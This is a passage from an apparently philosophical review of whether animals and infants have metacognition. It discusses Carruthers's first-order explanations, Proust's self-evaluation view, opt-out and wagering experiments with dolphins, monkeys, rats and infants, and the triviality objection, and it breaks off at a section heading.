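*Submetacognition* (2026), a conference paper, extends the doubt to almost all flexible action. It starts from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's explanation of how a subordinate ape could mislead a dominant one just by tracking where he is looking, with no idea of what he thinks. The paper proposes that people and animals likewise need access to their own behaviour to guide their actions, but rarely, perhaps never, need representations of their own mental states. For example, a monkey might notice its hand wavering between two keys and press a third, which would involve representing something about itself but not its mind. The comparative psychologists Crystal and Foote similarly say that an animal that discriminates one of its internal physiological states is not thereby metacognitive.

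### Risk, bad feelings and questions

A first-order explanation of behaviour uses only representations of the world, rewards and risks. Carruthers offers explanations of this kind, but he agrees with Smith that simple associations cannot account for the monkeys' choices, and he credits the animals with plans and working memory.

Suppose a monkey has to classify a screen of dots as sparse or dense. A correct answer earns food, an error brings a tedious time-out, and a third key skips to the next trial. Carruthers and Williams propose that the monkey anticipates the likely result of each response and picks the most attractive. To use invented figures, let food be worth 1, a time-out −1 and skipping 0.2. If the monkey gives a probability of 0.9 to the screen being dense, pressing "dense" is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it should answer. If the probability is 0.55, pressing "dense" is worth only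 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so it should skip. These probabilities are about the dots, but they lead to the same choices as an estimate of the monkey's own chance of being right, because the answer "dense" is right exactly when the screen is dense.

Carruthers and Brendan Ritchie have suggested how an animal might make such a choice without arithmetic. The monkey imagines pressing the "dense" key. Given what it has learned about the task, the press seems unlikely to succeed, and the monkey has a bad feeling about it. The same happens when it imagines pressing "sparse", so skipping seems better. This explanation fits a finding by Smith's group that monkeys skip less adaptively when a second task takes up their attention, which is expected if the choice depends on rehearsing actions in working memory.

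Proust also gives feelings a central role, and she and Carruthers could be describing the same feeling. She thinks it evaluates the monkey's own perceptual activity, while Carruthers thinks it makes an action look bad, much as the sight of thin ice makes stepping forward look bad. The rat neurons that Proust cites are hard for Carruthers to explain if the feeling is only about missing a reward. He could reply that a signal of accuracy helps an animal judge how an action will turn out. But that signal still varies with how well the animal is perceiving, so he has to explain why it does not represent the animal's perceiving.

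Carruthers offers a different explanation of memory tests in which a monkey sees a picture, waits, and then accepts or declines a test on it. He proposes that the monkey follows the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever picture it has in mind. If the image has gone, the monkey has nothing to put in place of X and declines, so it needs a memory but doesn't need to check whether it has one. Carruthers and Williams add that having or lacking a memory just consists in acting differently in the two cases. This is persuasive when the image is either present or absent, but less so when it is faint, because the animal then has to respond to the quality of its memory. Proust cites infants whose persistence in searching for a toy depended on both whether they had chosen correctly and how long they had had to remember its location.

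Other animals look for information before they act. If an animal looked for food, people would say that it did not know where the food was and wanted to know, which attributes to it a belief and a desire about its own knowledge. Carruthers and Williams think that this misdescribes animals and people alike. On their view, curiosity is an emotion directed at a question, such as *where the food is*, and is no more about one's own mind than fear of a bear is. It arises when a search of memory fails or when the animal does not recognise something. It prompts the animal to explore, and it ends when the animal forms a belief that answers the question. Carruthers and Williams think people describe curiosity as a desire for knowledge because children probably have no basic concept of it and so construct one from concepts they do have, such as wanting and thinking.

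Animals seem to want answers for their own sake. Monkeys and pigeons give up part of a reward to find out a few seconds early whether it is coming, although finding out doesn't make it any more likely. Hunger alone would not explain this, but it would make sense if the animals were asking a question about the world.

### How much a declined question proves

Bayes's rule makes it possible to calculate how much evidence should change one's mind. Let M be the hypothesis that the monkey declines because it represents its own uncertainty, and let D be the observation that it declines the hard trials. The probability of M given D is

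P(M | D) = P(D | M) × P(M) / [P(D | M) × P(M) + P(D | not-M) × P(not-M)].

Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher starts by giving M a probability of 0.5. She thinks a monkey that represented its own uncertainty would decline the hard trials with probability 0.9, and a monkey without such representations would decline them with probability 0.8, to avoid risk. Seeing the monkey decline them then raises the probability of M only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. If she thought a monkey without such representations would decline with probability 0.3, the result would be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. The same behaviour is stronger evidence for M in the second case because the rival explanation predicts it less well.

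Repeating the weaker test doesn't help much. Ten independent observations of that kind would raise a probability of 0.5 to about 0.76, roughly as far as one observation of the stronger kind. But repeated observations would not be independent, because a monkey that avoids risk in one experiment probably does so in the next. A better test is one where the rival explanation's prediction fails. Switching to new kinds of problem does this when the rival is a rule about lines on a screen, but it does little against the risk explanation, since a monkey that estimates risks would also decline unfamiliar hard problems.

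In 2014, Carruthers proposed a test that could count against M. If opting out does not depend on metarepresentation, autistic people should decline hard questions as well as anyone else, but their explicit judgements of their own confidence should be less accurate. Nicholson and colleagues later found this pattern, and performance on the two tasks showed almost no correlation in either group. That result is more probable if opting out does not use the resources that people use to judge their own confidence. Carruthers and Williams concede that the result could also mean there are two wholly separate forms of metacognition, which is close to Proust's view.

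The result also depends on the prior. If the prior is 0.2, even the stronger evidence raises the probability of M to only about 0.43. Carruthers and Williams give an evolutionary reason for a low prior. If metacognition were an ancient primate ability, natural selection should have made humans very good at it, because humans depend so heavily on learning. Yet human metacognition is only weakly accurate and develops late, while mindreading appears in infancy. But this argument relies mainly on people's explicit judgements about themselves. If those judgements have almost nothing in common with opting out, their poor quality is weak evidence about the ability that monkeys and people use when they opt out.

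Couchman and colleagues argue for the opposite conclusion on evolutionary grounds. They ask how the first animal to attribute desires to others could have done so if it had no acquaintance with wanting. They also note that no known species shows mindreading without showing metacognition. One could reply to the first point that an animal can want things without representing its wanting, so the first mindreader might have had desires but no thoughts about them.

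### The gatekeeper

Carruthers's early first-order explanations relied on the strengths of beliefs and desires, but strengths alone don't explain why an animal would pause to get more information. Suppose a monkey's tendency to press "dense" has a strength of 0.51 and its tendency to press "sparse" 0.49. If the monkey always acts on the stronger tendency, it presses "dense" and never pauses to look again. In 2008 Carruthers proposed that some species have a gatekeeping mechanism for such cases. When conflicting plans are too close in strength, the mechanism holds back the strongest one and starts a search for information.

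Couchman and colleagues reply that the gatekeeper is itself metacognitive. It takes the outputs of first-order cognition, assesses whether they are likely to produce a correct response, and changes the animal's strategy if they are not. They argue that this is what theorists have always meant by metacognition, so Carruthers's account includes the metacognition it was supposed to do without.

Carruthers's critics are right about the executive concept, and Carruthers concedes this in drawing his distinction. The gatekeeper stands above the plans and controls what happens to them. He can still deny that it represents them, since a pair of scales compares two weights without representing them as weights. Comstock (2019) doesn't side with the critics on this point either, and in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious* refuses to identify metacognition with the gatekeeper.

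But the denial is harder to sustain on the lenient version of the metarepresentation view. The gatekeeper needs some internal quantity that varies with how close the plans are, and the animal's behaviour depends on that quantity. On some theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. If one of these theories is correct, the quantity nonconceptually represents a relation between the animal's own plans, and Carruthers and Williams allow that nonconceptual representation can be metacognitive. Carruthers therefore needs a stricter theory of representation. He may not need the gatekeeper at all in opt-out tasks, because on his later account the monkey skips when skipping looks better than either answer.

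Couchman and colleagues also point to capuchin monkeys, which readily learned to press a key for displays of medium density but almost never pressed one to decline a trial. They argue that capuchins should have learned to decline as easily if declining were an ordinary first-order response. Carruthers and Ritchie suggested that capuchins are simply less sensitive to risk, and capuchins later began to decline when guessing became much less likely to succeed. This considerably weakens the comparison, but it does not show that macaques, which decline more readily, represent only risks.

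### Proust on curiosity

Proust's disagreement with Carruthers over feelings goes back at least to Proust (2009), *Overlooking metacognitive experience*. There she accepts that people sometimes interpret themselves as they interpret others, but objects that Carruthers has not shown that metacognition can't rest on subjective experience alone. Her objection is fair but limited. Showing that an explanation is unnecessary does not show that it is false, and Carruthers and Williams themselves say that monkeys might be aware of what they remember, even though they think the data do not support the claim.

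By 2019 Proust and Carruthers disagreed about less. Proust agrees with Carruthers that feelings do not metarepresent anything, and that curiosity can lead an animal to seek knowledge without a concept of knowledge. She notes that he had earlier tied the animal's feelings to external rewards such as food. Once he accepts that animals find information rewarding in itself, he has allowed a sensitivity to information that is distinct from the expectation of food. Proust thinks they still differ because curiosity, on Carruthers's account, controls cognitive actions such as attending without monitoring them.

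Proust doubts that curiosity could work like that. If a gap in information triggers it, something has to detect the gap. She asks what standard the animal applies, and whether it only detects that it is ignorant or also measures how uncertain it is. An animal that searches longer the less it knows would need a graded signal, and would have to adjust its standard as it learned. She thinks that if Carruthers filled in these details, he would be describing procedural metacognition under another name.

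This is a good reason to doubt that curiosity works without monitoring. It is a weaker argument against the metarepresentation view, because Carruthers can accept the graded signal and still deny that it represents the animal's ignorance. He says that calling such sensitivity metacognition trivialises the notion. Proust's reply shows at most that searching involves coupling, which is a large part of metacognition on the self-evaluation view but leaves the main question open on Carruthers's view.

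### Model-based and model-free metacognition

Carruthers's list of his own papers, *Articles on animals*, includes "Meta-cognition in animals: a skeptical look" (2008), "Basic questions" (2018) and "Model-free metacognition" (2022). In the last, he and Williams moved some way towards accepting metacognition in animals.

They distinguish two forms of metacognition. Model-based metacognition involves at least a simplified model of the thinker's own mind. For example, a woman who judges that she will forget a name by tomorrow relies on some idea of what memory is and how it fails. In model-free metacognition, a creature represents one of its mental states or processes without any such model, roughly as a fuel gauge registers how much petrol is in the tank without containing a model of the engine.

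Carruthers and Williams still find no good evidence that animals have model-based metacognition. Human confidence judgements are model-based, and recent studies suggest that these judgements share no resources with the behavioural tests researchers give to animals. Carruthers and Williams accept two of four possible cases of model-free metacognition in animals and reject the other two.

One accepted case is that curiosity, interest and the signals involved in a failed memory search include representations with the content *unknown*. This is a change from 2019, when Carruthers and Williams wrote that curiosity is sensitive to ignorance without representing it. On the new account, a bird that searches its memory for a food store and finds nothing would represent the location as unknown. This is much simpler than the thought "I do not know where the food is", because it includes neither a self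 nor the attitude of knowing. It is debatable whether the representation is about the bird's mind at all. A place can be unknown only to someone, but the bird might represent it simply as unexplored, which is a fact about the bird's dealings with the world.

The other accepted case is mental effort. Many animals can decide whether to concentrate on something, and Carruthers and Williams argue that these decisions depend on a continuously varying signal that represents how much the animal is using its executive resources. This case is clearer because the use of executive resources is a fact about the animal's mind, not its surroundings. The signal is therefore about a cognitive process, as metacognition requires, and the animal needs no concept of effort. But this gives little support to Proust's claim that animals evaluate their own chances of being right, because an animal can concentrate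 hard and still choose wrongly.

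## Opt-out experiments with animals and infants

In an opt-out experiment, the researcher sets payoffs for a correct answer, an error and declining. If these are 1, −1 and 0.2, the figures that illustrated Carruthers's explanation, an animal with a chance *p* of being right earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 by answering. That is more than 0.2 when *p* is above 0.6, so an animal that estimated its own chance of being right should answer above 0.6 and decline below it.

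An animal that never estimates its chances of being right can make the same choices. Suppose it keeps a running average, for each stimulus, of what answering has earned. If it classifies one tone correctly 90 per cent of the time and another only 55 per cent, the averages settle near 0.8 and 0.1. The animal answers when the average is above 0.2 and otherwise declines. Since the average approaches 2*p* − 1, this rule also puts the threshold at *p* = 0.6, but the stored number is a fact about the tone, much as a tree's usual yield of fruit is a fact about the tree.

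The rules give different results when the same stimulus is sometimes easy for the animal and sometimes hard. Suppose a monkey remembers a certain picture perfectly on half the trials and has forgotten it on the other half, when it guesses and is right half the time. Overall it is right on 75 per cent of trials, so its stored average is 0.5 and it always answers. A monkey that could tell the two kinds of trial apart would answer when it remembered the picture and decline when it didn't, earning 0.6 on average. It would be right on every test it accepted, but on only 75 per cent of the tests it had to take. In 1999 Inman and Shettleworth made this comparison of accepted and forced tests a standard for research on animal metacognition, and pigeons have not reliably met it.

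### The dolphin and the rival explanations

J. David Smith and colleagues reported the first experiment of this kind in 1995. A bottlenosed dolphin heard a tone and had to press the left paddle if its frequency was 2,100 Hz and the right paddle if it was anything lower, down to 1,200 Hz. The dolphin made more errors as the low tones approached 2,100 Hz. The researchers then added a third paddle that replaced the trial with an easy one, a tone of 1,200 Hz. The dolphin seldom used it after very low tones and used it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz.

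The dolphin could have produced this pattern by following a stored average of past rewards for each tone, because tones near 2,100 Hz had brought fewer rewards. On the self-evaluation view, a dolphin that did this was not monitoring its own listening, so the experiment leaves open whether the dolphin had metacognition. On the metarepresentation view, the question would stay open even if the dolphin had been uncertain on each trial, since "that was probably 2,100 Hz" is a thought about a tone, not about the dolphin's own mental state.

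In his 2009 review *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, Hampton sets four criteria for any laboratory demonstration of metacognition. He also describes three mechanisms that can meet all four without access to private mental states, and ways to rule out each one, which makes seven conditions in total.

| Condition | What it excludes |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers can score the main task for accuracy or efficiency | Claims about monitoring with no performance to check them against |
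| Performance on the main task varies | Uniform performance, which cannot show whether the animal tells good trials from bad |
| The animal has a second observable response, such as declining | Inferring monitoring from success on the main task alone |
| The second response correlates with performance on the main task | Declining at random or out of habit |
| The second response carries over at once to new stimuli and conditions | Environmental cues: the animal has learned which stimuli pay badly |
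| The animal makes the second response before it sees the test | Behavioural cues: the animal uses its own wavering or slowness as a signal |
| The animal cannot answer and decline at the same moment | Response competition: the animal declines because no answer attracts it strongly |

The dolphin's performance meets the first four conditions and none of the others. Smith's team had seen it waver near the threshold, so it could have learned to press the third paddle whenever it noticed itself wavering. All three paddles were also available together, so when a tone pulled the dolphin only weakly towards left or right, it was more likely to do something else, such as press the third paddle. To check whether the dolphin relied on environmental cues, Hampton proposes moving the whole task to a new range, with 3,100 Hz as the target and 2,200 to 3,099 Hz as the lower tones. A dolphin that had learned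 to avoid difficult trials should continue to do so at once, while one that had learned about particular tones would have to start again.

Smith (2003), in *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology*, argues that comparative psychologists are too ready to explain such results by learned cues. In one experiment he describes, two monkeys and seven people judged whether a box on a screen held exactly 2,950 lit pixels or fewer. Both species chose the "uncertain" symbol most often where they performed at chance on the main task. Near that threshold, a dense box and a slightly sparser one often look the same, so the impression cannot trigger a fixed response the way a red traffic light does. Smith concludes that the animal has to set a criterion and make a decision. That seems right, but the criterion could still come from a stored average of past rewards, since an impression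 that has led to reward only half the time will have a low average.

Smith's group ruled out learned cues more convincingly in a memory task. Monkeys saw four shapes in succession and then a fifth, and could either judge whether the fifth had been in the list or decline the trial. They remembered shapes from the middle of the list worst and declined most often when tested on one of these. The researchers had assigned 101 shapes to the positions at random, so nothing on the screen during the test showed which trials were hard. One monkey, Baker, also often declined when the fifth shape had not been in the list, though he was accurate on those trials. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow on them, which would mean that he was using his own slowness as the cue.

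Smith then simulated 226,981 virtual animals, each with its own pair of thresholds on a scale of memory strength. The best match reproduced Baker's responses to within about three percentage points on average, and its thresholds earned nearly the highest possible reward. But as Smith points out, optimal behaviour does not reveal how the animal produces it, because entirely different processes can produce optimal results.

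### Choosing before the test appears

If a monkey has to accept or decline a test before it appears, the choice cannot be a response to how the test looks. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested two monkeys in this way, with four new pictures a day. On each trial, a monkey saw one picture and then waited. On about two thirds of the trials, after the wait, it could take or decline a test in which it had to pick that picture out from the others. On the rest, it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a peanut, an error earned nothing, and declining earned an ordinary food pellet, which the monkeys liked less than peanuts.

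The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they accepted than on those they had to take. *Metacognition in animals*, by Crystal and Foote, reproduces one monkey's results for waits from 12.5 to 200 seconds. This monkey declined more often after long waits, and the gap in accuracy also appeared at those waits. Hampton sometimes showed no picture before the choice, and the monkeys declined the large majority of those tests.

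Hampton considers this experiment the hardest of those he reviews to explain without introspection. The monkeys could not have relied on learned cues, because the pictures were new every day and some trials had no picture. Nor could they have relied on their own hesitation over the test, because they chose before seeing it. The remaining possibility is that they associated an alert state or posture with taking the test and a drowsy one with declining it. But this would explain the trials without a picture only if seeing a picture caused the alert state. Hampton concludes tentatively in favour of introspection, because he reaches this view by eliminating alternatives from a list he admits is incomplete.

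Crystal and Foote think that one rival explanation survives, based on a model that Smith and colleagues published in 2008. Suppose a rat has to classify a noise as short or long. A clearly short noise creates a tendency of, say, 0.9 to press "short". This tendency falls to 0.25 for noises of middling length, and the tendency to press "long" is the mirror image, strongest for long noises. Past rewards have also given the "decline" response a tendency of 0.3 for every noise. If the rat always makes the response with the strongest tendency, it declines only when the noise is of middling length.

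The model also reproduces the accuracy gap between accepted and forced tests. The same noise sounds a little longer on some trials than on others, and the rat declines when the noise sounds middling in length, which is when it would be most likely to make an error. When the researchers remove the option to decline, the rat answers on those trials too and its accuracy falls. For Hampton's monkeys, Crystal and Foote replace the length of the noise with the fading of a memory, and they conclude that the model can explain his data as well.

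In 2009 Foote and Crystal applied the model of fixed attraction first to their own 2007 experiment. They had played rats noises of eight durations between 2 and 8 seconds and let them accept or decline the test before the levers appeared. A correct answer earned six pellets, an error earned none, and declining earned three. The rats declined difficult tests more often, and they did worse on difficult tests when they had to take them than when they chose to. Foote and Crystal agreed that the model explains these results.

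The reward sizes also make the results harder to interpret. With two levers, a rat that guesses is right half the time and earns three pellets on average, the same number it gets for declining. If it has any information, it earns more by answering. So a rat that wanted as many pellets as possible never had a reason to decline, however uncertain it was. The rats that declined may have disliked risk or preferred an immediate reward.

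A defender of the self-evaluation view can accept the model for Hampton's monkeys and still call them metacognitive. When all the responses are available together, the tendencies compete and nothing need evaluate them. But Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take the test before they could give an answer. The strength of their memory affected a decision about whether to rely on it, which is coupling even if the mechanism only compares that strength with a fixed value. A defender of the metarepresentation view will apply Carruthers's rule that the monkey takes the test only if it has a picture in mind, which the monkey can follow without representing its memory at all.

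Later work makes learned cues still less likely but does little to settle this disagreement. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found that six monkeys transferred the decline response across three tests of generalisation. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five images and asked which of two had come first. The monkeys were less accurate when the two had appeared close together, and they declined those tests more often. Order is not a feature of either image, so a rule about having a picture in mind would need to be extended to cover it. The monkeys could see the test when they chose whether to decline, so response competition could have contributed to their choices. This may matter, because Hampton (2019) reports that monkeys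 gain more accuracy from declining when they can see the test than when they decide beforehand.

Researchers have also let animals look for information instead of declining a test. Call and Carpenter hid food in one of several opaque tubes and let children, chimpanzees and orangutans bend down and look through the tubes before choosing. Most looked when they had not seen the food go in and chose without looking when they had. Rhesus monkeys later did the same. The monkeys had few test trials, and each tube was equally likely to hold the food, so they had little opportunity to learn a cue. Hampton still thinks response competition could explain their behaviour, because a monkey that knows where the food is will reach for it before doing anything else. Perner and Dienes interpret the task similarly.

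### Betting and waiting after the answer

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) asked monkeys for a judgement after they had answered. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* summarises their memory task, in which a monkey saw six pictures and then nine, only one of which had been among the six. The monkey touched the picture it thought it had seen before and then chose one of two symbols. The high-confidence symbol brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the low-confidence symbol brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after correct answers than after errors, even before receiving any feedback.

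The monkeys had learned to bet on perceptual judgements, such as which of nine lines was longest, and they carried the betting over to memory tasks. A stored average for each stimulus can't easily explain this transfer, since long lines and familiar pictures have no visible features in common. Response competition can't explain the bets either, because the monkeys placed them after answering. Slowness still could, because the monkeys took longer over wrong answers and bet low after long delays. A monkey that had learned to bet low after a slow answer could apply that rule to any task.

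Hampton treats an animal's slowness to respond as a public cue, since an observer could time it and use it too. Proust can reply, as she does to Kornell's doubts about hesitation, that the animal uses the delay through a private feeling. Carruthers could accept the feeling and say that it made the large reward seem unlikely.

The bet is also awkward for the self-evaluation view because it comes too late to affect the answer, like the student's feeling after she has handed in her exam. A defender again needs the functional version of the requirement, and has to suppose that the signal behind the bets guides the monkey's thinking on other occasions.

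Kepecs and colleagues (2008) measured confidence in rats by how long they would wait for a reward. A rat smelled a mixture of two odours, went to one side or the other depending on which odour dominated, and waited there. It could give up at any time and start again. A simple model that treats confidence as the distance of the evidence from the boundary between the two answers accounts for how long rats wait.

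A hypothetical example shows why this model predicts something that a stored average does not. Suppose the boundary is 0 and positive impressions favour odour A. The rat's impressions of the mixture vary from trial to trial, normally distributed around some average with a standard deviation of 1. If A dominates the mixture, the rat chooses correctly when its impression is above 0 and wrongly when it is below.

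| Average impression | Share correct | Average distance from boundary when correct | Average distance from boundary when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no information) | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

If the mixture carries no information, confidence is the same after correct choices and errors. As the mixture gets easier, confidence rises after correct choices and falls after errors, because an impression of an easy mixture is rarely far on the wrong side. A stored average has only one value for each mixture, so it cannot differ between a correct choice and an error.

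The rat experiment supports the self-evaluation view more than the dolphin experiment does. The signal varies with how well the rat has processed this particular smell, and it affects whether the rat stays with its choice. But the same distance from the boundary also determines how probable it is that odour A dominates, and a rat that waited longer when this was more probable would behave identically. So the experiment rules out the first-order explanation based on a stimulus's history, but not the one Carruthers and Williams propose, which is based on present evidence about the world.

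*Knowing Ourselves Together* cites experiments on rodents and monkeys in which inactivating parts of the prefrontal cortex changed how well the animals' confidence tracked their accuracy without changing the accuracy itself. If confidence were only the strength of the tendency to answer, it would be difficult to change one without changing the other. The paper infers that some second-order computation may be involved, but adds that it could be automatic and learned from reward. Such a computation is compatible with procedural metacognition, but it would satisfy the metarepresentation view only if it also represented the first-order computation.

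### Infants who persist or change their minds

Goupil and Kouider (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, adapted the idea of waiting to infants. In their first experiment, 29 infants aged 18 months watched an adult hide a toy in one of two boxes. A curtain then hid the boxes for 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds. Then the infant pointed to a box and received it. The toy was in a pocket the infant could not reach, so even infants who had chosen correctly found nothing. The researchers timed how long each infant kept searching.

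The infants pointed correctly more often than chance only after the 3-second delay. They searched longer after correct choices than after errors, but the overall difference was barely statistically significant (p < 0.05) and came from the 3-second trials.

Goupil and Kouider considered whether infants might simply search longer when they remember the toy's location well. If so, they argue, infants should have searched for less time as the delay grew and the memory faded, but the study found no significant effect of delay by itself. Search time differed between correct and wrong choices when the infants had some memory to rely on, but not when they were guessing, as in the first two rows of the table. However, the model behind the table also predicts less persistence on the hardest trials, because the average distance from the boundary is 0.80 when there is no information and about 1.17 in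 the second row. Confidence therefore predicts the missing effect of delay no better than memory strength does, and a sample of 29 may have been too small to show an effect.

The second experiment tested whether infants use their confidence to choose what to do next. On half the trials, after pointing, the 22 infants received a box that they could not open. They could ask their caregiver to open it or reach for the other box. After a 3-second delay, infants who had pointed correctly were more likely to ask for help, and those who had pointed incorrectly were more likely to switch. After a 12-second delay, when they pointed no better than chance, this difference disappeared.

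On the self-evaluation view, this is the most valuable infant result, because the infants revised their decisions and did so more often when the decisions were wrong. But a first-order explanation is also possible. An infant might point carelessly at the left-hand box and then reach for the right-hand box, where she remembers the toy. She would be acting twice on her memory of the toy, without evaluating her first choice.

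In the third experiment, 55 infants aged 12 months saw a face flash up on the left or right of a screen for between 50 and 300 milliseconds, then waited for it to reappear in the same place. They looked toward the correct side more often than chance only when the flash had lasted at least 200 milliseconds, and in those trials they kept looking longer after a correct choice than after a wrong one. The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp. When adults make an error, a negative voltage appears over the front and centre of the head after about 100 milliseconds. Infants showed a similar signal after about 400 milliseconds, and it was stronger after errors, but only when they had been able to see the face.

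This signal is good evidence that one-year-olds' brains register errors before anyone tells them. It is weaker evidence of coupling, because the researchers could not work out how the signal was related to the infants' looking, which was how they expressed confidence. A defender of the metarepresentation view can also question what the signal is about. On the usual account of the signal in adults, it arises from comparing the response a person made with the one she should have made. If the same is true of infants, the infant's brain is comparing two eye movements.

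Once children can talk, researchers can compare what they do with what they say. Proust describes a study by Paulus and colleagues in which children of three and a half learned pairs of pictures and then rated their confidence in their answers on a row of smiling faces. Their spoken ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but after correct answers they looked longer at the faces that stood for high confidence. Bernard, Proust and Clément (2015), in *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, gave 82 children an opt-out task and three tests of whether they understood that people can have false beliefs. Success on the opt-out task did not appear to be related to success on the false belief tests.

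Proust takes such results to show that self-evaluation does not depend on attributing mental states. Carruthers takes the similar finding in autistic adults to suggest that opting out is not metacognitive at all. Both theories predict that the two abilities will occur separately, so finding more cases will not decide between them. The gap in young children may also depend partly on how adults ask. In *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, whose title adds "If Asked Appropriately", experimenters asked 32 three-year-olds and 32 five-year-olds one plain question, "Do you know which animal it is?" If three-year-olds can answer such a question, researchers will have to look for the separation in younger children.

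### Difficulty or uncertainty

Perner's argument applies to every experiment in which an animal transfers its declining to a new task. Suppose a monkey learns to decline when lines are nearly equal and then declines when a picture is hard to recognise. Researchers conclude that it has learned to respond to its own uncertainty, because the tasks seem to have nothing else in common. Perner replies that both tasks are also difficult. "This one is difficult" is a judgement about the trial, not about the monkey's uncertainty, and a monkey that declined whenever it judged a trial difficult would transfer its response perfectly.

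Given the payoffs from the start of this section, the two descriptions lead to the same rule. If a trial's difficulty is the chance of getting it wrong, then answering when difficulty is below 0.4 is the same as answering when one's chance of success is above 0.6. This is why Langland-Hassan can redescribe Proust's second accumulator as a gauge of difficulty without changing the mechanism or its outputs.

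Langland-Hassan uses this to question Hampton's conditions, which Proust adopts. If difficulty is an environmental cue, then experiments that rely on transfer have not excluded environmental cues. If it is not, someone has to explain how it differs from the heat of a room, which presumably is one.

Hampton's distinction between public and private information partly answers this. Whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book is private information, because you have to search your memory to find out and nobody else can judge as well. Whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology is public, because a friend who knows what you do for a living can judge about as well as you can. The difficulty of the dolphin's tones was also public, since anyone with a frequency meter could have ranked them. The difficulty of the monkeys' task in Hampton's experiment was partly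 public, because any monkey remembers less after a longer wait. But when two trials had the same wait, the only difference between them could be how well this monkey remembered the picture. In that case, as with the rats, "difficult" has to mean difficult for this animal at this moment.

Perner can accept that and keep his argument. A woman with a fever may find a room hot when the thermometer shows 18 degrees. Nobody else could have predicted her judgment from the room alone, but it is still a judgment about the room. This leaves the original disagreement about whether a monkey that relies on the state of its memory must also represent that state to count as metacognitive.

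To find out whether an animal represents its own mental states, researchers would need a non-verbal test designed specifically to detect thoughts about those states, and Langland-Hassan knows of none. He asks Proust what such thoughts make possible that her procedural metacognition doesn't already provide. She mentions refraining from impulsive action and rejecting what conflicts with one's values, but he thinks stronger competing desires or changing evidence could explain both. Perner and Carruthers face the same question if they want non-verbal behaviour to count as evidence for their kind of metacognition.

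## The triviality objection to the self-evaluation view

On the self-evaluation view, a rat that waits longer for its reward after a correct choice has metacognition, because a signal about its own processing affects what it does next. Critics reply that the same arrangement exists in any animal that can steer a limb. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If monitoring that regulates a cognitive process is enough for metacognition, then controlling a movement and combining sight with touch are both metacognitive.
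2. Neither is metacognitive in any sense that matters.
3. So monitoring that regulates a cognitive process is not enough for metacognition.

The objection's conclusion is only that coupling between monitoring and control is not sufficient for metacognition, so a defender can accept it and still hold that coupling is part of metacognition. But she then has to say what else metacognition requires, and the added requirement has to do more than rule out counterexamples.

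Carruthers raises the objection against the idea that curiosity and similar feelings are metacognitive. Proust reports his worry that if prediction and monitoring count as implicit metacognition, the label will also cover the motor system, the integration of the senses and the emotions. In a 2018 footnote, Carruthers considers the suggestion that curiosity is implicitly metacognitive because a curious animal detects its own ignorance. He replies that people can call that metacognition if they like, "but it completely trivializes the notion".

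Whether a sense of "metacognition" matters depends on what people want the word for. Langland-Hassan wanted to understand an organism's awareness and knowledge of its own mind, and a criterion that covers everyday movement seems not to serve that goal. (He makes the charge against a neighbouring view, on which any nonconceptual representation of one's own states is metacognitive.) He adds in a note that the question is more delicate than he can address there. People who favour the X and Y definition could reject the second premise and say that metacognition is very common. But then nobody would need experiments to find out which animals have it. Pigeons have not reliably passed opt-out tests, but a pigeon's controlled landing on a branch would be enough to show that it has metacognition. Proust does not give this reply.

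### Combining sight and touch

Suppose a man judges the width of a small box by looking at it and holding it. His eyes suggest 50 millimetres and his fingers 55. The errors of the two senses are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre for sight and 2 for touch. The most precise way to combine the estimates is to weight each by its reliability, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. That makes 1 for sight and 0.25 for touch, so the weights are

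sight: 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8  
touch: 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2

The combined estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51 millimetres. Its standard deviation is about 0.9, slightly lower than that of sight alone. If the light fades and the standard deviation of sight rises to 4, the reliability of sight falls to 0.0625. The two weights swap, and the estimate moves to 54 millimetres.

Citing Ernst and Banks, Nagel reports that people's weights are almost perfectly optimal. So the man's nervous system responds to how well his eyes are working and relies on them accordingly. This looks like the monitoring and control of a cognitive process, and he need not notice any of it.

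Nagel nevertheless uses Proust's own definition to deny that the process is metacognitive. In *The Philosophy of Metacognition*, Proust defines metacognition as a set of capacities through which one operating cognitive subsystem is evaluated or represented by another. According to Nagel, no second subsystem evaluates the man's sight. She relies on a proposal by Ma and colleagues about how groups of neurons encode a range of possible values. On their account, a wider spread of neurons fires when the visual signal is noisy, and this by itself reduces the effect of sight on the combined estimate.

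That could work by multiplying two bell curves, one centred on 50 for sight and one centred on 55 for touch, each as wide as the errors of that sense. The product peaks at 51. If the curve for sight is widened until its standard deviation is 4, the peak moves to 54. This doesn't require anyone to measure the width of a curve or calculate the weights 0.8 and 0.2, so the weights describe the result but need not exist anywhere in the mechanism.

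If this is right, the first premise is false of sight and touch on Proust's definition, because there is no monitoring apart from the processing itself. But this defence depends on how the system is built. Imagine a robot with a camera and a touch sensor, in which a separate module estimates each sensor's error from its recent record and then sets the weights to 0.8 and 0.2. The robot gives the same answers as the man, but one of its subsystems does evaluate the others. Proust's definition would count the robot's estimate of the box as metacognitive but not the man's. A critic can restate the first premise about the robot. If neuroscientists discovered such a module in the human brain, few people would conclude that feeling a box in the dark had been metacognitive all along.

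### Correcting a reach

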